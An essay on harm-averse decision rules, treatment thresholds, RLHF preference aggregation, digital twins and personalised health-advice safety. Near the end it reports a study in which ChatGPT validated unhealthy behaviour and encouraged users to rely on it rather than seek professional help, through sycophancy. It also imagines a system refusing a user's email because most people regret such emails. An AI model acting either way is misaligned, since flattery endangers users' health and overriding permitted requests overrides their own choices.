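Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, found two faults in this solution. First, the player's values can be written as different formulas that agree when the only possible outcomes are life and death, but when he enters probabilities instead, one formula recommends the seven-chamber gun and another gives −1/21 again. Second, the formula that recommends the safer gun does so only because that gun has a higher survival rate, so the extra weight on harm no longer has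 any effect. Gelman and Mikhaeil probably wouldn't mind returning to the standard rule, but someone averse to causing harm would not have got what they wanted.

Koch and colleagues also argue that the same numbers can support a sensible decision in a different setting. Suppose 5/6 of arrested people would commit no new crime before trial if a judge released them, and 6/7 would commit none if she demanded cash bail. If each person's outcomes under the two choices are independent, bail would prevent a new crime for about 14% of people and cause one for about 12%. The judge might reasonably release them all, because she is more reluctant to do harm through state power than to miss a chance to prevent a crime.

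The judge's decision is reasonable, but she could reach it without a special aversion to causing harm. Bail is a burden on everyone who has to pay it or go to jail. If she thinks the burden on each person outweighs 1/42 of the benefit of preventing a rearrest, she should also release them under the standard rule. Koch and colleagues mention that a burden of this kind can reverse the decision under the standard rule.

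### Three treatments in a circle

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) showed that counting the people helped and hurt can lead to circular advice when there are more than two treatments. It uses the example of an imagined patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't become active. The patient has six possible outcomes, from worst to best: death within a year, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, continued latent infection, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

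| Treatment | What happens | Average on scale 1 | Average on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop resistance to strong antibiotics, 1/2 recover with side effects | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose. Between half and two-thirds of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, so she prescribes them. Between half and two-thirds would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so she switches. But between two-thirds and five-sixths would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics, so she stops treatment and is back where she started.

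The doctor's preferences form a circle because she counts how many people gain and ignores how much. Saving a patient from death counts the same as sparing another patient some nausea. Expected utility avoids the circle because each treatment gets a single average score, and ranking treatments by score can't produce a circle. The last two columns use scales on which death is worth 0 and a perfect cure is worth 10. The four outcomes in between are worth 3, 4, 5 and 9 on scale 1, and 1, 5, 8 and 9 on scale 2. The two scales rank the treatments in opposite orders, so the doctor still has to find out how bad each outcome would be for her patient.

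### A proof of coherence

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions acts as though maximising expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two gambles. Their preferences must be transitive, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Their preference between two gambles must stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Finally, tiny changes in probability must not cause sudden changes in preference.

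Koch and colleagues prove that harm-averse preferences can meet all four conditions if they apply to a fuller description of what happens, which includes both the person's actual outcome and the outcome he would have had under every other option. Taking strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment then counts as different from taking them when the alternative was weak antibiotics. The doctor's three comparisons therefore involve six different things, so the preferences don't form a circle.

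She could also score all three treatments together, using one utility function that takes every outcome into account. This never produces a circular ranking either, but her preference between two drugs may then depend on how well a third one works, even if her patient can't have it. In a deliberately artificial example from Koch and colleagues, drug A always works and drug B works half the time. The utility function assigns value to A only when a third drug would have failed. If the third drug works for a quarter of patients, A scores 0.75 and ranks above B, which scores 0.5. If it works for three-quarters, A scores 0.25 and ranks below B, even though B is half as effective.

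The proof rebuts the claim that harm-averse preferences are logically inconsistent, but it gives no reason to have them. Consistency is not a very demanding standard, since almost any pattern of choices becomes consistent if the options are described in enough detail. Koch and colleagues claim no more than consistency, and they think statisticians should work out the best decision for a given utility function and leave the choice of function to the decision-maker.

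### Which preferences the data can serve

Even a consistent preference is of little use to an adviser who can't tell which option satisfies it. Suppose a drug would save one man and kill another. In a second pair, one man would recover and the other would die whether or not they took it. In either pair, one man would recover if both took the drug, and one would recover if neither did, so a trial can't distinguish the pairs. The trial can guide a choice only if treating the first pair is worth as much as treating the second. Treating the second pair changes nothing and scores 0. Treating the first scores 1 for the man saved and −λ for the man killed, and the total, 1 − λ, is 0 only if λ = 1. If harm is given any extra weight, the drug's value therefore depends on whether patients are like the first pair or the second, which the trial can't show.

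Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general version. They assume that, among people with the same recorded features, treatment was unrelated to how people would fare under each option. Under this assumption, the data are guaranteed to identify the better policy only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. When there are only two options, every utility of this form leads to the same recommendations as some ordinary utility based only on what actually happens. One way to avoid this restriction is to assume that the treatment never hurts anyone, but that assumption rules out the harm the utility was meant to weigh.

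With three or more options, a decision-maker can use some new kinds of preference. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release someone, supervise them or detain them. She may regret detaining a person who would have committed no crime under supervision. A decision based on data can account for that regret because it depends on only one unseen outcome. She may also want a special penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. The data aren't enough to determine how often this happens, because it depends on the combination of two outcomes for the same person, one under release and one under supervision.

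### The patient's preference and the adviser's duty

Some people seem to care about what they would have had if they had chosen differently. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. But most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility for money fits both choices, because the second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Koch and colleagues show that regret can explain both choices. Someone who turns down a certain $3,000 and wins nothing knows exactly what they missed. Other theories explain the same choices, so the choices don't prove that people feel regret.

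A patient may similarly feel that it would be worse to die after agreeing to take a drug than to die of the disease. The adviser can respect this feeling without estimating how many people the drug kills. Suppose recovery is worth 100 to him, death without the drug is worth 0, and death after taking it is worth −*d*. Taking the drug then has an expected value of 49 − 0.51*d*, against 21 for declining, so he should decline if *d* is more than about 55. This counts every death after taking the drug, including those the drug didn't cause, but neither he nor his family could tell the difference.

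The case is different if the adviser, rather than the patient, is averse to causing harm. Koch and colleagues, quoted in Mikhaeil's blog post *The Application Matters* (2026), say a physician may reasonably prefer standard care, avoiding harm even when this lowers the expected benefit, because a utility function expresses the decision-maker's preferences. But the patient is the one who loses that benefit. If he simply wants to live, an adviser who applies λ = 3 on his behalf cuts his chance of recovery from 49% to 21% to avoid the risk of causing his death. That protects the adviser's conscience, or perhaps her legal position, but leaves the patient worse off. In *Survey Statistics*, Gelman similarly accepts that such utilities make sense psychologically but rejects them as a standard for institutions.

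Mikhaeil doubts that "first, do no harm" was ever meant as a formula. The phrase isn't in the Hippocratic Oath, and one history traces it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. The American physician Louis Lasagna objected that a doctor who took it literally would have to deny everyone important treatments, since only useless remedies are certain to be harmless. A Hippocratic text tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads this as a professional commitment to each patient, which includes weighing benefits against risks according to the patient's own values. He contrasts it with an 1835 report on gallstone operations, in which four mathematicians wrote that statistics must strip a man "of his individuality".

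A commitment like this can still limit what an adviser may do. Sarvet and Stensrud propose that a doctor does harm when she gives a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given the relevant facts about the patient. This fits medicine's practice of judging doctors by whether they took due care. If two treatments have equal average results, a doctor may prescribe either, even though each probably kills some patients whom the other would have saved.

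An adviser who acts for one person can accept that limit without reducing his chances. The limit also gives her a reason to ask what he would choose before she relies on the average. If he is unconscious and nobody knows his views, she should give him the drug, because he is much more likely to want to live than to have a special dread of dying from a treatment.

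## Learning what the person wants

Most patients can say what they want, and two people with the same risk may have good reason to choose differently. Suppose a preventive drug is sure to stop an illness but has unpleasant side effects. Taking it costs *H* to someone who would have stayed well anyway, and gains *B*, after allowing for the side effects, for someone who would have fallen ill. If the risk of falling ill is *r*, the expected gain from taking the drug is

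*rB* − (1 − *r*)*H*,

which is above zero when

*r* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

Anna and Tom both have a 15% risk, but Tom minds the side effects more.

| | *H* | *B* | Threshold | Expected gain at a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.15 × 90 − 0.85 × 10 = 5 |
| Tom | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0.15 × 70 − 0.85 × 30 = −15 |

Anna should take the drug and Tom should not. Most people couldn't state *H* and *B* as numbers, but they may be able to say how many needless courses of treatment they would accept to prevent one illness. Anna would accept nine, and Tom would accept two but not three.

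An institution that sets one threshold decides for everybody how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. The 2% threshold that doctors commonly use for suspected blood clots implies that missing a clot is 49 times as bad as investigating someone who doesn't have one.

### When a patient can only rank the outcomes

Some people can say which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. In heart failure, for example, most people would rank death as worse than a stroke, and a stroke as worse than a hospital stay. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (Parnas, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose treatments from such a ranking alone.

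Ideally, an adviser would know how likely a patient is to prefer his outcome with the treatment to his outcome without it. Nobody sees both outcomes, so Parnas and colleagues compare pairs of different people who share the patient's description, one treated and one untreated. Their rule is to treat the patient if, over many such pairs, the treated person does better more often than the untreated one.

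For the man with the deadly disease, the treated person recovers and the untreated one dies in 0.49 × 0.79, or about 39%, of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.51 × 0.21, or about 11%. The difference, 28 percentage points, is the CATE. So when there are only two possible outcomes, the new rule leads to the same advice as the old one.

With more outcomes, the rules can give different answers. Parnas and colleagues give the example of a programme that slightly lowers many people's salaries and greatly raises a few. Suppose 100 people have the same description and salary, and the programme would lower the pay of 95 of them by $20 a month and raise the pay of the other five by $1,000. The average gain is $31, so a rule based on the CATE favours the programme. The pairwise rule does not, because a treated person earns less than an untreated one in 95% of the comparisons.

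If nobody can tell who the five winners are, each person faces a 5% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 95% chance of losing $20. Many would take that gamble, though Parnas and colleagues think the average is misleading here. The pairwise rule leaves out the size of the gains, which is sensible only if the person can't judge that size or doesn't care about it. Leaving it out can also make the advice circular, as it did for the patient with latent tuberculosis.

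The proportion of wins can also differ from the chance that this patient would do better with treatment. The two are equal if the records include everything that makes one person's outcome better than another's, or if each person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent given the recorded facts. Parnas and colleagues think independence is unlikely. In their simulations, correlation between the two outcomes badly biased the estimates of how well a rule would do, but the rules remained nearly as good. They judged the rules by the same ranking of outcomes used to learn them and assumed that ranking was already known, so someone still has to find out how the patient ranks the outcomes.

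### One reward for many raters

Developers of chatbots have to decide what good advice looks like for millions of people, and they usually rely on pooled ratings. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes in three steps. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts these judgments, and they then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model gives each answer *a* a score *u*(*a*), and usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is

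e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Fitting these ratings requires scoring the direct answer about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The gap would be the same if every rater were unsure and chose the direct answer 60% of the time. The scores therefore don't show whether people disagree with one another or are each unsure.

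A language model trained only to maximise the reward would always give the direct answer, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the model's behaviour before this training. If the earlier model gave both answers equally often, the odds of a direct answer become

(60/40)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, the model gives the direct answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time, so a modest majority among the raters becomes near-unanimity in the answers.

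*On the Algorithmic Bias* proposes a different penalty that makes the mix of answers match the raters' preferences. The model then still gives the minority's answer some of the time, but not specifically to the people who want it. If users are split the same way as the raters, a 60/40 mix gives people the answer they prefer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if everyone gets the direct answer. A model that knew each user's preference could give everyone the answer they prefer.

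### Hidden context and what followed

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a shared reward model learns when its raters differ. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity. The paper proves that the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

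The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose raters also see a third answer, with far too many caveats. From best to worst, the 60% rank the answers direct, careful, excessive, while the 40% rank them careful, excessive, direct. The direct answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, averaging 60%. The careful answer wins 40% against the direct one and 100% against the excessive one, averaging 70%. The careful answer now gets the highest reward, although most raters still prefer the direct one.

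Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns from training to mention it less.

| | Share of users | Value of grant information | Value of other content |
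|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 9 | 10 |
| Low income | 20% | 60 | 10 |
| Average | | 19.2 | 10 |

The shared reward favours the other content, because 80% of users prefer it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the single reward as that of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's ratings. The paper measures this kind of loss as "distortion", which is the best achievable average value divided by the average that training delivers. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same content, the distortion here would be 19.2/10, or about 1.9.

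Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In a dataset that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, this showed where the two conflicted. Developers can tell from a wide range that raters disagree, but not which raters a particular user would agree with.

Later work has tried to preserve the disagreement or make better use of it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends collecting and combining ratings differently for different qualities of an answer. That seems right, since a rater who disagrees with the majority about a drug dose may be mistaken, while one who disagrees about caveats has a different taste. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the starting model often leans towards the majority too,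 so the usual penalty for moving away from that model pulls everyone's answers towards the majority. It uses separate starting models for majority and minority groups. But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard method still assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences.

### Four ways to learn about one user

A chatbot can learn about its user in several ways, and each of them still depends on other people's data.

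| Method | What comes from the user | What comes from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Stated circumstances | Facts in the request | What such facts usually imply |
| Memory | Facts and preferences from earlier conversations | Which of them are relevant now, and what they imply |
| Personal reward model | Ratings or choices between answers | The ways in which tastes tend to differ, and a first guess about a new user |
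| Questions before advising | Replies | Which questions tend to change the advice |

Some designs for personal reward models give each user an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises their tastes, and feed it to a model that all users share. Others train several specialist models, for example one that is brief and one that is thorough, and merge them in different proportions for different users. The system can then learn a lot from a few ratings, because they only have to place the user among known kinds of taste. But those few ratings can't reveal a preference that no one in the training data had. The system also has to balance a user's own ratings against a first guess based on other users, which is the same problem as weighing a patient's own results against the average effect in other people.

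### Predicting a named person's answers

A "digital twin" is a language model given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers compare its answers with the person's own to test how much the model can infer about someone from a description.

A twin can be accurate without having learned anything about the person it models. If most people answer about 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, predicting 70 for everyone will usually be close. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) therefore splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. The paper scores twins from four public datasets against a method that predicts the average for everyone.

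| Data | Accuracy of the twins | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation in deviations that the twins explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, a long survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| New studies with people from the same pool | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average beat the twins in all four. This comparison somewhat favours the average, because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't see. The last column is more informative. The twins were fairly good at predicting which questions people in general would score high or low. In the new studies, their average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.77. But they were poor at predicting how one person would differ from the rest.

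People's answers also vary from one day to the next, and no twin could predict that variation. Twin-2K-500 asked the same people some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted. Most of the persistent part was specific to the question, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. For example, one person may like jazz and dislike coriander more than most people do. The twin recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

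Longer descriptions helped a little. In the new studies, the share of variation explained was 0.1% with no description, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record of the person's earlier answers. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve on that. Training the models further on human answers made their predictions vary almost as much as real people's answers do, but it didn't make the twins more like the particular people they represented. They recovered even less of the question-specific part.

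A simple regression used the same personal records but could also learn from other participants' answers to the question. It explained 9.0% of the variation in the new studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The records therefore contained some of the relevant information, and data on how similar people had answered made it usable.

Other studies differ on how much personal detail adds. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 74.8% with a full personal record and 74.6% with demographics alone, while random answers scored 62.9%. An earlier study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 for accuracy on a general survey, compared with 0.74 for demographics alone. A score of 1 would mean that a twin matches a person's answers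 as well as the person's own later answers do. An interview may capture more than a questionnaire, or the interview topics may have been closer to the survey's.

Predictions also depend on which parts of a person's history the model sees. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) searched each person's history for answers relevant to the new question, instead of giving the model the whole transcript. Across 600 cases, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 57.3% to 62.3%. The gain was similar when measured against the answers people gave on another occasion.

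Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models predicted personality test scores close to the population average, or to their own default guesses, whatever they read about the person. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Such twins may help a company that wants to know how much customers will like a product on average, but an adviser who wants to know whether Tom minds side effects more than Anna does should ask him.

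### The same advice for different people

A person's circumstances can also affect whether advice is safe, whatever they want. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Another language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a profile written by a health or finance professional.

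The judge rated the same answers with and without the user's profile. For users with few vulnerabilities, the answers scored 5 or 6 with the profile. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with a chronic illness, heavy debts and little support, the score fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

Users could supply some of this information themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts to each question and collected new answers. One version used the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the other used those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither version fully closed the gap. The exact scores depend on the judging model, which the researchers did not check against a large set of human ratings.

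In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same idea to real conversations. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A judging model rated the responses on the same scale, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk. For 5,657 conversations, earlier chats had revealed something relevant about the user's health or situation. The judging model rated these conversations both with and without that information.

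| | India | Brazil | Nigeria | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk without the user's history | 29% | 26% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk with the user's history | 44% | 43% | 52% | 51% |

The judge rated about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk as high-risk after learning the user's history. Changes in the other direction were much less common. Ratings changed the most for advice on fitness and lifestyle, where the share of high-risk conversations rose from 28–38% without the history to 55–68% with it. For example, fasting or lifting heavy weights is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

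In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read, the user had usually disclosed the relevant fact, either in that conversation or an earlier one. They conclude that ChatGPT used what it knew to adapt its tone and content, but not its warnings. That conclusion may be too harsh in some cases, because the model may not have had access to everything the user said in earlier chats. A judge who reads a list of someone's illnesses may also become more cautious about any advice. Giving the judge another user's history would show how much of the drop comes from a mismatch between the advice and the person.

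The volunteers were not typical of their countries, and the researchers measured risk rather than actual outcomes. Even so, the two studies suggest that a model can use memory to help someone without predicting their tastes. A model that remembers that someone has an ulcer can rely on medical knowledge that applies to nearly everyone with one.

### Approving, asking and benefiting

What a person asks for, what they approve of and what benefits them can differ. Someone might ask for help with an angry email to his boss, approve of the draft and regret sending it the next day. A chatbot's developers can easily observe the request and a rating of the draft, but they rarely find out what happened after he sent it. A reward model trained on immediate ratings learns to predict approval, even if it is built for a single user.

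In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, agreeing with users sometimes seems to have worked against them. Of 400 sampled health conversations, 128 were high-risk, and in a quarter of those ChatGPT validated unhealthy behaviour or encouraged users to rely on it instead of seeking professional help. Most of these cases came from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users. The cases were concentrated in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where some users were in a mental health crisis. The study didn't record whether users liked the responses or came to harm, so it shows that agreement can conflict with judged safety, but not that users approved of responses that harmed them.

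A system that tried to serve people's interests regardless of their requests would have the opposite fault. It might again treat this man as the average of other people, refusing to write the email because most people regret such emails, even though he has thought about it for a month and is ready to resign.

### Instructions as evidence

OpenAI addressed this tension in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Within firm limits that it sets, OpenAI now asks its models to serve what people value and to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is.

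A model can use evidence besides an instruction to learn what someone wants. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new part of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone prefers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that a model shouldn't overgeneralise from this context or let it override the details of a request.

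The Spec rejects both literal obedience and optimising for "immediate approval". It also warns that a model undermines a person's ability to choose when it privately decides what he "really" wants. If a model predicts that a user might regret a request, it can point out consequences he has overlooked and help him think again. But it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as his actual decision.

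The digital-twin studies are a good argument for this rule. An instruction comes from the person, while a model's prediction of his tastes is based mostly on other people and misses most of what is particular to him. The argument is weaker when the instruction rests on a factual mistake. If a woman with an ulcer asks for a three-day fasting plan, her request shows that she wants to fast, but not that she would still want to if she knew the danger. If the ulcer is in the model's memory, the model should warn her before writing the plan.

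It is unclear how well models follow the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. One hard case is deciding when to interrupt someone with a question. The Spec recommends asking when a request is unclear.

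The treatment threshold helps determine when an adviser needs to ask what a person wants. At a 5% risk, neither Anna nor Tom should take the drug, and at 40% both should, so asking how much they mind the side effects wouldn't change the advice. At 15%, an adviser who doesn't ask has to give them the same advice and will be wrong about one of them. Population data can show that people's thresholds commonly range from 10% to 30%, and so that it's worth asking, but the adviser can learn that Tom's is 30% only from his reply.
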